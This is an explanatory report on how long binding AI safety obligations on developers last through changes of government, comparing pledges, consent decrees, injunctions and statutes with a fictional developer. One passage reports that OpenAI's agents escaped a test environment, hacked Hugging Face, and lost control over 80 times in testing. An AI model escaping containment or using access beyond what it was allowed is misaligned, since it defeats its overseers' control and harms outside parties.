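# How durable are binding safety obligations on AI developers when governments change?

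## What makes a safety obligation binding, and how can it end?

A safety obligation on an AI developer (a company that trains and releases advanced AI models) is a duty to take a precaution, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or letting outsiders inspect the company's security. The duty is binding when someone outside the company can penalize it for ignoring the duty. Governments in the United States create such duties by passing laws, winning court orders, and negotiating settlements with companies they have investigated or sued.

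Elections change who represents the government in these arrangements. A new president chooses the leadership of the Justice Department and, over time, of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Most US states elect their attorney general, the chief legal officer who can sue companies on the public's behalf. Incoming officials inherit the agreements their predecessors signed, including ones they would not have made.

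A fictional developer, Larkspur, must pass an audit by an independent firm before each of its largest training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Each audit takes several weeks and covers Larkspur's security and its controls on the model. Then an election brings in officials who think the audits slow the country down. If Larkspur now starts its next run without an audit, the consequences depend first on the legal instrument that imposes the duty.

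### From a pledge to a statute

The weakest instrument is the public pledge. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. On paper, this is similar to Larkspur's audit. But the accord is voluntary, so a signatory that never hires the auditor risks little more than embarrassment.

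Consumer protection law offers one way to hold companies to their safety pledges. It forbids them to deceive the public, so a false assurance about safety can be grounds for a lawsuit. The California Attorney General's Office is trying this against OpenAI. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public of strict control over its experimental models while breaking its own internal policies. If that theory succeeds, pledges will carry more legal risk than their signatories probably expected.

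A memorandum of understanding (MOU) here means a signed agreement between a company and a public authority that no court has entered as an order. OpenAI signed one with California's attorney general in October 2025, during its corporate restructuring. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists "safety will be prioritized" among the concessions. Other terms were more concrete. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of the company, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation had one year to add a director who does not also sit on the for-profit board, and did so about six weeks before the deadline. If a company breaks such a term, the authority can try suing on the agreement as a contract, or it can revive the objection it gave up in exchange. Either way, it has to start a new case, and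 the company may argue that the MOU was never an enforceable contract.

A consent order is a settlement that an agency issues as its own order, without a court's approval. For example, in August 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to finalise 20-year orders against Cox Media Group, which had sold advertisers a fake AI listening service (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining consent decree*). The maximum penalty for breaching a final FTC order is $53,088 per violation, and under the FTC's statute each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation. If a court treated Larkspur's unaudited run as one continuing failure lasting 90 days, the maximum would be 90 × $53,088, or about $4.8 million, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. But the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations, and it can be very large. Facebook paid $5 billion for violating its 2012 order.

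In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file criminal charges but postpone pursuing them while the company meets set conditions, often for about three years. The company normally accepts a statement of facts at the outset, so if it breaks the agreement, prosecutors can pursue the original charges and use its admissions against it. This threat is serious as long as prosecutors are willing to carry it out. They generally decide whether a breach has occurred, and US judges have little power to review that decision.

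A consent decree is a court order whose terms the parties negotiate, and breaching it is contempt of court. Rijo describes a typical one from 2019, against Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok. It banned future breaches of the children's privacy law, required the company to delete data from the accounts of children under 13, imposed a $5.7 million penalty and required ten years of compliance records. The government could require sworn reports and interview staff. The order also covered "successors and assigns", which would matter a good deal if an AI developer merged or reorganised. In August 2024 the government sued TikTok again, partly over the record-keeping duties in that order. Under a similar decree, a judge could fine Larkspur for every day of the unaudited run or order it to stop.

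A litigated injunction is a court order imposed after a contested case. The court can enforce it with the same contempt powers, but the company never agreed to it and so keeps the right to appeal, which companies usually give up when they sign a consent decree. A temporary injunction lasts only while the case proceeds. A statute requires no lawsuit or company's consent, and it covers every developer that meets its definitions.

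| Instrument | Who must agree to it | Who enforces it | What a breach costs | Who can release the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The company | Nobody directly | Reputation; possibly a deception suit | The company itself |
| MOU or contract | The company and a public authority | The authority that signed | A contract suit, or the return of the authority's old objection | The authority, by waiver or a new agreement |
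| Agency consent order | The company and a majority of the agency's voting commissioners | The agency, in some cases through the Justice Department | Civil penalties; for FTC orders, up to $53,088 per violation | The agency |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | The company and prosecutors, with a limited role for a judge | The prosecutors | Trial on the original charges | The prosecutors |
| Consent decree | The company, the plaintiff and a judge | The plaintiff, by asking the judge to act | Contempt: fines, stricter terms, an order to stop | The judge, usually at a party's request |
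| Litigated injunction | A judge; the company's consent is unnecessary | The plaintiff who won | Contempt, as above | The same judge, or a higher court |
| Statute | A legislature and, normally, the president or governor who signs it | An agency or attorney general; sometimes private plaintiffs | Whatever penalties the law provides; often an injunction too | The legislature, by repeal; a court, by striking the law down |

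The ranking is rough, and it measures force, not durability. The last column matters most when the government changes. A deferred prosecution agreement is among the most frightening documents a company can sign, but the officials who run the prosecutor's office after an election can release the company almost on their own. A consent decree may be less frightening, but the same officials would have to persuade a judge to end it.

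### Five ways an obligation ends

An obligation ends most completely when a court or agency sets it aside, or vacates it. Nothing remains to enforce, and a later government that wants the audit back has to build a new case or negotiate a new deal. The government that holds an order sometimes asks for this itself. In April 2018, Rijo recounts, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division moved to terminate nearly 1,300 old judgments that it said no longer protected competition. Many were decades old and had no end date, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens to orders that are still active and contested.

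Modifying an order changes some of its terms and leaves the rest in force, but it can remove a safety measure just as vacating the order would. If a judge lets Larkspur replace the outside audit with an annual letter from its own chief executive, the audit requirement ends even though the decree and its reporting schedule remain in force.

The third exit is non-enforcement, which requires no filing. The obligation stays on paper, but officials take no action against breaches. They can assign too few staff to an order, accept compliance reports with little detail, or announce that they have other priorities. No judge has to approve, and outsiders may take years to notice. The risk for Larkspur is that the next government can decide to enforce the obligation. Federal law generally allows five years to sue for civil penalties, and a presidential term lasts four. A new administration that moved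 quickly could therefore still seek penalties for an unaudited run from the first months of a friendly predecessor's term. After two friendly terms, most of those early breaches would be too old to penalize. Because of this risk, a cautious company would want a formal release and might keep paying for audits even if officials had not asked to see them.

Newer law can also override an obligation. A legislature can repeal the statute behind an order, or Congress can remove a state's requirements through preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. A new federal statute could instead replace Larkspur's audit with something stricter. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the Democrats who won back control of Congress in the November midterms as stressing the need to regulate AI.

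Finally, obligations expire. Early antitrust decrees were perpetual, but in 1979 the Antitrust Division began including sunset clauses, usually of ten years. FTC consent orders commonly last 20. A ten-year decree spans two or three US presidential elections and a 20-year order spans five, while a three-year deferred prosecution agreement may span none. Officials with quite different views will therefore oversee a long-term order at some point. The wording of an obligation can also end it early without anyone noticing. If Larkspur's decree defines "largest training runs" by a fixed amount of computation, and the company learns to build equally capable models with less, the duty stops applying years before its end date.

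### When the government and the company both want out

Much of the best-known law on ending decrees comes from cases in which the decree bound a government. Judges placed school districts, prisons and police departments under long supervision, and the officials in charge later wanted it to end. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1992, a Massachusetts sheriff asked to put two men in cells that a decree reserved for one. The inmates, who had brought the original case, opposed him, and they had lawyers and an obvious interest in the outcome.

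In a decree against Larkspur, by contrast, the company is bound and the government is the plaintiff, the party entitled to enforce. After the election, new officials take over the government's side of the case. If they dislike the audits as much as Larkspur does, the two can jointly ask the judge to end the decree, and no one will be there to defend it, because the public, whom the audits protect, is not a party. The judge still has to decide, under tests that differ somewhat for public and private defendants, but will hear evidence and argument from only one side. If the judge seems reluctant, the government can instead stop enforcing the decree, since American courts rely on the parties to report breaches and do not look for them on their own.

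Larkspur also has a lasting reason to want the decree ended, because it binds only the companies that are party to it, and Larkspur's competitors train without the weeks of delay. OpenAI has already made a similar argument in response to the suits against it. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports its spokesperson saying that the company wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". This is a reasonable point about fairness, and a developer bound by a decree would make it to a new administration.

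A new government may instead want the audits more than the old one did, in which case Larkspur faces an ordinary dispute with a motivated opponent. The effect of an election also depends on who holds the order. A presidential election replaces the leadership of the Justice Department but not the state attorneys general, so it does not change who controls a decree that a state won in its own courts. No election would change who controls an injunction that private plaintiffs had won.

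### Is any leading developer under such an order?

As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer is known to be under a consent decree or litigated injunction on the safety of its advanced models, though there may be a little-noticed FTC order or foreign judgment that touches on the subject. Some developers are under long federal orders on other matters. Google's 2011 FTC settlement over its Buzz social network required 20 years of privacy audits, which makes it a fair precedent for the form of Larkspur's duty, though it concerns personal data.

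Several plaintiffs are asking courts for orders on AI safety. The request closest to Larkspur's audit comes from Florida, whose attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. A federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a circuit court in Highlands County (News Service of Florida, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*) for a temporary injunction. The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*) and from offering ChatGPT to minors. No ruling on the request is known.

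Eight more states filed coordinated suits in October, alleging that OpenAI concealed ChatGPT's risks to public safety (Nagle, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety*). California sued on 16 November over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

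In the broadest request, four nonprofits ask a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). That is a lot to ask of one trial court under a general unfair competition statute, and a narrower order on testing and oversight looks easier to win. Anthropic, one of the defendants, itself told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in October that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, 2026).

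## Why would a government bind its successors, and should it be able to?

State attorneys general are seeking court orders against OpenAI that could stay in force after they leave office. An official might want that because she distrusts her successors. Economists have found a second reason, which would apply even if she stayed in power forever and never changed her mind.

### Threats that nobody believes

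Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses in a flood plain. If people were sure it would never pay for dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. But once houses stand there, protecting them is the best policy. People can predict this, so they build there, and the Army Corps of Engineers later puts up the levees. The government's refusal to pay is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best policy to announce but will no longer be the best one to follow when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the source of this example, made time inconsistency a central problem in economics.

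They define a policy as consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that officials will choose the same way later. In a version with two periods, the official who acts second treats everyone's first-period decisions as fixed. But people made those decisions while guessing what she would do, so her policy influenced them before she adopted it. The consistent policy ignores that influence. It therefore matches the best overall plan, which accounts for it, only if expectations about the second period don't affect what people do in the first, or if the effect makes no difference to society's welfare.

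By the same logic, a government that always did what was best from today onward would cancel patents, because letting everyone copy an invention is efficient once it exists. Inventors would then stop counting on patents. Kydland and Prescott mainly applied this argument to inflation. In their model, a policymaker who picks the best option each year ends up with more inflation than one who must keep prices stable, and unemployment is no lower.

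This problem can arise even when officials are honest and far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott attribute it to the lack of a mechanism that makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect decisions people are making now. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on political conflict. Elections add a separate difficulty, because the next official may have different goals as well as different incentives.

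A government regulating Larkspur, the fictional developer from the previous section, could easily face the same problem as the government in the flood plain example. Suppose it announces that it will block any model the company trains without strong security. Larkspur spends a billion dollars on a model, skips the security and asks to release it anyway. Blocking the model would now waste the billion dollars and might give a foreign competitor the lead, so even officials who meant the threat have reason to accept a fine and an apology instead. Larkspur's managers can foresee this before they spend anything. A court order makes the threat more believable, because officials who want to relent must also persuade a judge.

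Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules instead of deciding case by case, but they assumed that officials know how the system works and which policy would be best. Nobody knows either of these things about AI safety. A testing requirement written in 2026 may be useless for the models of 2030, so binding a successor to it is riskier than binding a successor to honor patents.

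### How much repeal risk can an obligation survive?

We can calculate when doubt about whether an obligation will last undermines it. Suppose Larkspur must install security systems at a one-time cost of $100 million or pay penalties of $30 million a year, starting now. The company values a dollar due next year at 90 cents today, a discount factor of 0.9. Each year there is a probability, *h*, that the obligation will end permanently.

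This year's penalty is certain. Next year's counts for 0.9 as much, and Larkspur pays it only if the obligation has survived, which has probability 1 − *h*. Each later penalty therefore shrinks by the same factor, 0.9(1 − *h*), and the whole series adds up to:

30 / (1 − 0.9(1 − *h*)) million dollars

| Yearly chance of repeal (*h*) | Chance of repeal within four years | Expected penalties | Does Larkspur install the systems? |
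|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $300 million | Yes |
| 10% | 34% | $158 million | Yes |
| 22% | 63% | $100 million | It breaks even |
| 25% | 68% | $92 million | No |
| 50% | 94% | $55 million | No |

Larkspur stops investing once *h* passes about 22%, so an obligation can be more likely than not to be repealed within a presidential term and still be worth obeying. This threshold depends on the penalty. The FTC's maximum penalty comes to about $19 million a year if a court counts one continuing violation, and at that level Larkspur stops investing once *h* passes about 10%. A heavier penalty can make up for an obligation's short expected life. At a 25% yearly chance of repeal, raising the penalty from $30 million to just over $32.5 million would be enough to make Larkspur invest.

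In practice, however, the risk of repeal is concentrated around elections. Suppose the vote is a year away, with an even chance that the winner cancels the obligation. Larkspur can install the systems now for $100 million, or it can pay one $30 million penalty, wait for the result, and install them next year only if it has to. Next year's $100 million is worth $90 million today, and there is an even chance of avoiding it, so waiting costs 30 + 45 = $75 million on average, and Larkspur waits. If instead the election has just taken place and the obligation is safe for four years, the penalties over those years alone are worth $103 million today, so Larkspur installs the systems at once. An official who wants a company to build something expensive should therefore get the order early in her term and set a deadline well before the next election.

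The audits, by contrast, require no lasting investment, so Larkspur can compare the fee and delay of each one with the penalty it expects for skipping it on that run. A repeal in 2029 would hardly affect its choice in 2027, unless the next government also forgave old breaches. Durability matters most for precautions that are expensive to start and slow to produce benefits, such as rebuilding a data center so that thieves cannot copy a model.

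The calculation leaves out several reasons to invest. People harmed by a model can sue, a bad accident would damage the company's reputation, and Larkspur has its own interest in preventing theft of its models. Any of these could justify spending the $100 million even without a government order. The calculation also leaves out one reason to hold off, which is that Larkspur can lobby for repeal and has $100 million more to gain from succeeding if it has not yet bought the systems.

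### Evidence from telephone networks

Once a telephone company has laid cables, it cannot move them to another country, so a government can then force its prices down until they barely cover running costs. A company that expects this will not lay the cables. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, used case studies of Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom to compare how each country's political institutions and regulatory processes limited officials' power to exploit the companies, and how the telephone sector performed as a result.

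They found that performance could be satisfactory under many kinds of regulation, as long as something restrained arbitrary action by officials. The British case is the most encouraging evidence that a government can bind itself. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) reports that investment in the sector jumped even though the United Kingdom had little experience of regulating utilities and no constitutional protection against official discretion. Parliament could have rewritten the rules at any time, but the regulator had to go to the competition authority before it could change a company's license over the company's objection. Apparently, a commitment that can be broken can still attract investment if breaking it takes several steps and more than one institution.

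Five case studies cannot settle how much of the investment came from commitment, because governments were also privatizing telephone companies in the same period, the technology was improving, and customers wanted more lines. A more serious weakness of the comparison with AI is that a telephone company wants the government to keep its word and will go to court if it does not, while Larkspur would prefer that the government forget about the audits. A safety obligation may therefore have no defender as rich and well informed as a telephone company.

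### What officials gain from tying their successors' hands

Political scientists start from a less flattering view of officials, who may lose power and want their victories to last. In the 1980s, Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that winning coalitions design an agency's structure and procedures to "stack the deck" for the outcomes they prefer (recounted in Levinson and Sachs 2015, *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*). For instance, a legislative majority can decide who must be consulted or who has to prove that a product is dangerous, and those choices continue to favor its allies after it loses power.

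In Terry Moe's gloomier version, the winners fear the next government, so they load an agency with detailed rules and deadlines that leave later officials little discretion. Their opponents, who often have enough votes to demand a compromise, push for features that will make the agency fail. The public gets an agency that neither side designed to work well. A safety decree could likewise end up both rigid and weak if an attorney general worried about her successor specifies every test in detail while the company's lawyers bargain for exceptions.

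In a formal model published in 2002, Rui de Figueiredo considered groups that alternate in office and can protect their policies by giving up some of their own flexibility. Groups that rarely win elections have the strongest reason to do so, while a group that expects to win most elections would rather keep its freedom to adjust. If the model is right, the longest and most rigid AI settlements should come from officials who expect to be out of office soon.

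Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, tested these motives on the spread of independent regulators in Europe. Only a few existed in the early 1980s, but by the end of the century they were common across countries and sectors. He attributes part of the spread to governments trying to make credible promises while they privatized utilities, and part to their fear that a later government would reverse their policies. His study measures when governments created these regulators, not whether companies believed the promises. A regulator can also lose its independence, as the FTC did.

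American governments of both parties have used settlements to lock in policy, sometimes to regulate less. *Consent of the Governed or Consent of the Government?* (Morley 2014) describes a dispute over federal land in Utah. The Clinton administration had begun an inventory of 5.7 million acres to see which areas qualified as wilderness, and later extended similar protections to land that narrowly missed the definition. Utah sued, and environmental groups then asked to join the case to defend the protections. The next day, Utah and the federal land agency, by then under a new president, submitted a consent decree, which the court entered. In it, the agency agreed that it had no authority to carry out such inventories.

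The second Trump administration has used the method more aggressively. Just Security's *Trump's Use of Consent Decrees to Dismantle Policy* describes a rule on credit card late fees that trade groups had challenged under President Biden. In April 2025 the government joined them in asking for a judgment against its own rule, and the judge granted it the next day in three paragraphs. The administration has also sued Republican-led states over laws it disliked and settled the same day. By June 2026 the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Erosion of DOJ Settlement Norms and Implications for Environmental Law* (2026) was predicting that the Justice Department would keep using these tactics on environmental policy.

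### The case against binding successors

Many people who favor AI regulation would object to those settlements. Their general objection is that voters choose officials so that the officials can change things. If a departing administration can turn its preferences into court orders, the next election decides less than voters thought it did. McConnell (1987), in *Why Hold Elections?*, made this argument about consent decrees and gave it a constitutional basis. He argued that because presidents serve fixed terms, a president who controls how his successors use their powers exceeds his own powers.

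Rabkin and Devins (1987), in *Averting Government by Consent Decree*, added that Congress gives discretion to a public office. When an agency settles a lawsuit by promising to use its discretion in a certain way, a private group can go to court to enforce that promise. The group then holds part of a public power, although voters did not elect its members and cannot remove them.

The most forceful judicial statement of the objection came in a case about Chicago's slowness to pay people who had won lawsuits against it. In the early 1980s these plaintiffs waited 47 months on average, because state law charged the city only 6% interest on what it owed while banks wanted about 15%. After a court ruled against the city, its lawyers agreed in 1984 to a decree with no end date, which required the mayor to ask for enough money each year to pay promptly. An appeals court later overturned the ruling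 behind the decree, but the trial judge still enforced the decree. By 1993 interest rates had changed, and the city had no reason to pay late and only wanted control of its budget back.

In *Evans v. City of Chicago*, the full appeals court released the city from a consent decree. Easterbrook (1993) wrote for the court that "what one mayor decrees during his four-year term, another may revoke". He asked why a city lawyer should be able to bind future councils with a judge's signature when a council cannot pass an ordinance that its successors may never repeal. In his view, officials' consent alone is not enough to bind their successors, but a decree can bind them if it rests on a substantial claim under federal law, which city officials could not change anyway, or if it settles a real doubt about what that law requires.

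The objection is stronger because an administration can easily sign a settlement that its successor may find hard to escape. The best-known federal example is the Flores settlement, a Clinton-era agreement on how the government may detain migrant children. *The Attorney General's Settlement Authority and the Separation of Powers* (Brewer, 2020) describes how judges used it to stop detention policies of both the Obama and Trump administrations. Whether that was a failure of democracy or a success for the children depends partly on one's view of the policies.

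In 1986 Edwin Meese, President Reagan's attorney general, tried to limit the practice. His policy required one of the Justice Department's three most senior officials to approve any settlement that gave away certain kinds of discretion. An administration that restrains itself this way gives up the chance to lock in its own views. The Heritage Foundation's *Use and Abuse of Consent Decrees in Federal Rulemaking* praises the Reagan administration for accepting that loss.

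### A proposal to reopen decrees after elections

The Federal Consent Decree Fairness Act, which senators considered in 2005, would have written the objection into law. Greve (2005), who supported the bill, explained its terms to a Senate subcommittee in *Federal Consent Decree Fairness Act (S. 489)*. A state or local government under a consent decree could ask a judge to change or end it four years after it began, or whenever the elected government changed. The plaintiffs would then have to prove that the decree was still necessary to protect a federal right. If the judge did not rule within 90 days, the decree would end automatically. The bill did not apply to constitutional cases, school desegregation decrees or injunctions that courts had imposed after a contested case.

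Greve argued that officials often like being under a decree because it protects their budget from the legislature and lets politicians blame a judge for unpopular spending. He cited Tennessee's Medicaid program, where he said the rules in several decrees cost the state an extra $43 million a month. Opponents replied that 90 days was too short to examine years of complicated facts, and that the bill would bring politics into the courts. Greve thought politics was already in the courts, since officials also sign decrees for political reasons. Congress did not pass the bill, though a House subcommittee held a hearing on a later version in 2012, as Butler and Harris (2014) note.

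The bill would not have affected a decree against Larkspur, because it covered only governments as defendants. If its rules were extended to companies, the burden of defending the decree would fall on the plaintiff, which after an election might be an administration that wants the decree gone. That administration could free Larkspur simply by staying silent. In the earlier calculation, the chance of repeal within four years would then be roughly the chance that a candidate hostile to the decree wins the next election. If that chance is even, it works out at about 16% a year.

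### Replies to the objection

Brewer thinks McConnell's constitutional argument would rule out far too much, because presidents routinely make decisions that outlast their terms. They issue pardons, which nobody can undo, and designate national monuments, which, on the view Brewer adopts, only Congress can abolish. The Constitution sets an end to a president's term but not to the president's policies.

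He also questions whether easy reversal treats governments equally. In his example, one administration protects a piece of land, the next wants to mine it, and a third would protect it again. If the second can cancel the protection and dig, the third has no choice left. Easy reversal looks neutral but favors whichever government wants to do something irreversible. The same could plausibly happen with AI. If one administration lets Larkspur drop its security audits and a foreign intelligence service copies the model, no later administration can undo that. This reply is convincing for precautions against permanent losses, but much weaker for requirements whose lapse a later government could repair, such as the format of a safety report.

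The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected the broad version of the objection in *Authority of the United States to Enter Settlements* (1999). Most of an agency's discretion comes from statutes. The office reasoned that if Congress may let an agency commit itself for six months, it may also let the agency commit itself for six years, even if an election falls in between. The later administration is still carrying out the law as Congress wrote it, and Congress can change that law. The office made an exception for powers that come directly from the Constitution, such as the pardon power, which no settlement can restrict.

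These commitments are also weaker in practice than they look. Brewer notes that judges are very reluctant to fine federal officials for contempt or threaten them with prison, so compliance depends mostly on professional norms and embarrassment. He would let administrations settle freely, but have courts review the resulting policy afterward as they would any other agency decision. That would catch some abuses, such as a government using a friendly lawsuit to cancel a rule without the usual public comment, but it would do less about a lawful settlement that the next government dislikes.

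### When the decree binds a company

Nearly all of this argument concerns decrees that tell a *government* what to do. Morley has doubts about consent decrees of every kind, but his warning about entrenchment concerns cases in which the government is the defendant, and the Office of Legal Counsel remarked that the problem typically arises in those cases. Easterbrook contrasted governments with companies, writing that a corporate board may make commitments that continue after new directors take office. If Larkspur's board agrees to ten years of audits, making a later board pay for them is not undemocratic.

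The decree would not force the new administration to do anything either. The administration could ask the judge to end the audits, or leave breaches unpunished, and Congress could override the whole arrangement. Voters who want the audits to stop would still have several ways to end them, and the decree would mainly slow them down. That delay seems reasonable if the audits protect against something serious. *Frew v. Hawkins* and *Horne v. Flores*, the Supreme Court decisions most concerned with returning power to newly elected officials, fit Larkspur's case poorly because both involved state officials under court supervision, and the decree would not put the new administration in that position.

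The objection is still partly right, because a decree against one large developer can become the industry standard through private negotiation, without a vote. Easterbrook's test is useful here, though he wrote it for governments. If a decree settles a strong claim that Larkspur deceived the public about its security, there is a good basis for requiring security audits. But if the legal claim is weak and the terms amount to a complete code for training AI models, critics can fairly say that the attorney general and the company have legislated between themselves.

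The more serious danger is what the government promises in return. Companies settle in exchange for something, usually an end to the claims against them. Suppose a friendly administration accepts a light annual review from Larkspur and promises not to sue over its security for 20 years. A stricter successor would inherit that promise, and Larkspur would go to court to enforce it. Larkspur might lose, because courts tend to read such promises narrowly when they limit a later government, but some promises would hold. Brewer points out that due process prevents an administration from unilaterally canceling its predecessor's agreement not to prosecute, and that such an agreement cannot be reversed at all if it is unconditional.

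So settlements may protect leniency better than they protect safety. A company will defend a government's promise to leave it alone, much as the telephone companies did, but if the company has promised to be careful, the only party with a right to complain may be a government that has lost interest. Giving officials more power to bind their successors would probably benefit developers too.

### Making a policy last without a court order

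A government can also protect a policy by giving someone a reason to fight for it. No rule prevents Congress from repealing Social Security, the federal pension program. But President Franklin Roosevelt designed it to build support, and boasted that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment. Formal entrenchment makes change harder through legal rules, such as a required supermajority.

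They identify three ways a government can bind its successors. It can strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents, as Wisconsin's Republicans did in 2011 when they restricted public-sector unions but exempted those that had endorsed the governor. It can change who belongs to the political community, for example by driving polluting industries abroad. Or it can move decisions to an institution that its friends are likely to control. A coalition worried about climate change might create tradable emission permits, because companies that own valuable permits will resist abolishing the system.

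Courts and scholars treat formal entrenchment as suspect and mostly ignore functional entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs consider two explanations, that formal entrenchment does more harm and that courts can identify it more easily, and find neither fully persuasive. If they are right, officials could still bind their successors under a ban on long decrees, and the ban would favor those who can do it by other means. Some of those means are worse than a decree, which a judge can at least read, hear objections to and change.

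For AI safety, the functional route would most obviously start with a requirement that every developer pass audits. That would create an auditing industry that wants to keep its customers, and developers that had already paid for strong security would have a reason to make newcomers pay too. Both groups would be protecting their own interests, so they might fight just as hard for audits that had stopped catching anything. A decree against Larkspur alone would attract much less support, since it might keep only one audit firm in business.

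## When will a court change or end a consent decree?

The company and the government cannot cancel an audit decree by themselves, even if few people defend it. In federal court, a party seeking relief from a judgment must file a motion under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Paragraph (5) gives three grounds: the judgment has been satisfied, released or discharged; a court has reversed or vacated an earlier judgment on which it was based; or "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable". Most disputes over old decrees concern the last ground. "Prospectively" limits the relief to the future, so a company that skipped an audit last year may still owe a fine for it. "Equitable" roughly means fair in the circumstances, and the Supreme Court has had to work out what that requires.

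State courts have their own rules. Florida is suing OpenAI in state court, where the rule is worded almost the same as the federal one. California's Civil Code also lets a judge change a final injunction when that would serve "the ends of justice", which sounds easier to satisfy. State judges may look to the federal decisions but do not have to follow them.

### Meatpackers, railroad workers and shoe machines

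In 1920 the government sued the five leading American meatpackers, alleging that they had divided the livestock market among themselves and were moving into other foods. They owned refrigerator cars and branch warehouses, so they could distribute groceries at almost no extra cost, and they allegedly cut prices just long enough to ruin smaller rivals. Without admitting anything, the companies accepted a decree that broke up the combination and barred them from 144 other lines of goods, mostly foods such as fish, fruit and vegetables. Ten years later two of the companies, Swift and Armour, asked for permission to sell groceries, arguing that the trade had changed completely. A lower court let them sell groceries wholesale, and the government appealed.

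In *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932), Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the Supreme Court that a judge can always change a consent decree, because it is an act of the court and not merely a contract. But he set a very demanding test. The companies had to show that the dangers behind the decree had "become attenuated to a shadow". Swift and Armour each still sold more than $1 billion of goods a year, while their thirteen chief competitors together sold $407 million, and both could still distribute groceries cheaply enough to drive out rivals. The growth of chain stores had not removed that danger. Cardozo also found that the companies had not shown the required "grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions". The decree lasted until 1981.

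A change in the law was a stronger reason to modify a decree. In 1945, 28 nonunion employees of the Louisville and Nashville Railroad sued the company and its unions for discrimination. They settled for $5,000 and a decree that prohibited discrimination against nonunion workers. At the time, federal law banned union shops, in which employees have to join the union, but Congress legalized them in 1951. The unions asked the judge to adjust the decree. He refused because they had made a promise and the new law permitted union shops but did not require them.

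In *System Federation v. Wright* (1961), the Supreme Court held that this refusal was an error. Justice Harlan reasoned that a court's authority to enter such a decree comes from the statute it enforces, so the parties cannot "purchase from a court of equity a continuing injunction" to protect a right that Congress has withdrawn. He relied on a nineteenth-century case in which the Court ordered the owners of a bridge over the Ohio River to raise or remove it, then lifted the order after Congress declared the bridge lawful. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, pointed out that at least seven of the original 28 employees still worked for the railroad and had given up valuable claims in exchange for the decree. If a government dropped its claims against Larkspur, the fictional developer in the earlier sections, in return for audits, and Congress later undid the bargain, the government could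 make the same complaint.

The government can also ask a court to make a decree stricter. After a trial, a judge found in 1953 that the United Shoe Machinery Corporation had monopolized its market. He rejected the government's request to split it into three companies, imposed milder restrictions, and told both sides to report back in 1965. The government then said that United still dominated the market and asked him to split it in two. He thought *Swift* prevented this, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp.* (1968). It read *Swift* as limiting defendants, who may not escape a decree until they show that its purposes "have been fully achieved", but not a plaintiff whose decree has failed to work.

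An administration that wanted stricter oversight of Larkspur could cite *United Shoe* if the audits kept missing serious problems. But its position would be weaker than the government's was in 1968. A trial court had found that United broke the law, so the court had a duty to end the monopoly. A company that settles usually admits no violation and agrees only to the terms it signed.

### The two steps in Rufo

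*Swift* left judges who were supervising schools and prisons little room to adjust when a plan went wrong. In one such plan, officials agreed in 1979 to build a new Suffolk County jail in Boston with 309 single cells, based on a forecast that the number of male prisoners would fall from 245 to 226. The number rose instead, and officials enlarged the plans. But in 1989, with the jail still under construction, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells.

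The lower courts applied *Swift* and refused. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court set out a more flexible test for decrees that reform public institutions. The party seeking a change must establish two things:

1. "a significant change in facts or law warrants revision of the decree"; and
2. "the proposed modification is suitably tailored to the changed circumstance".

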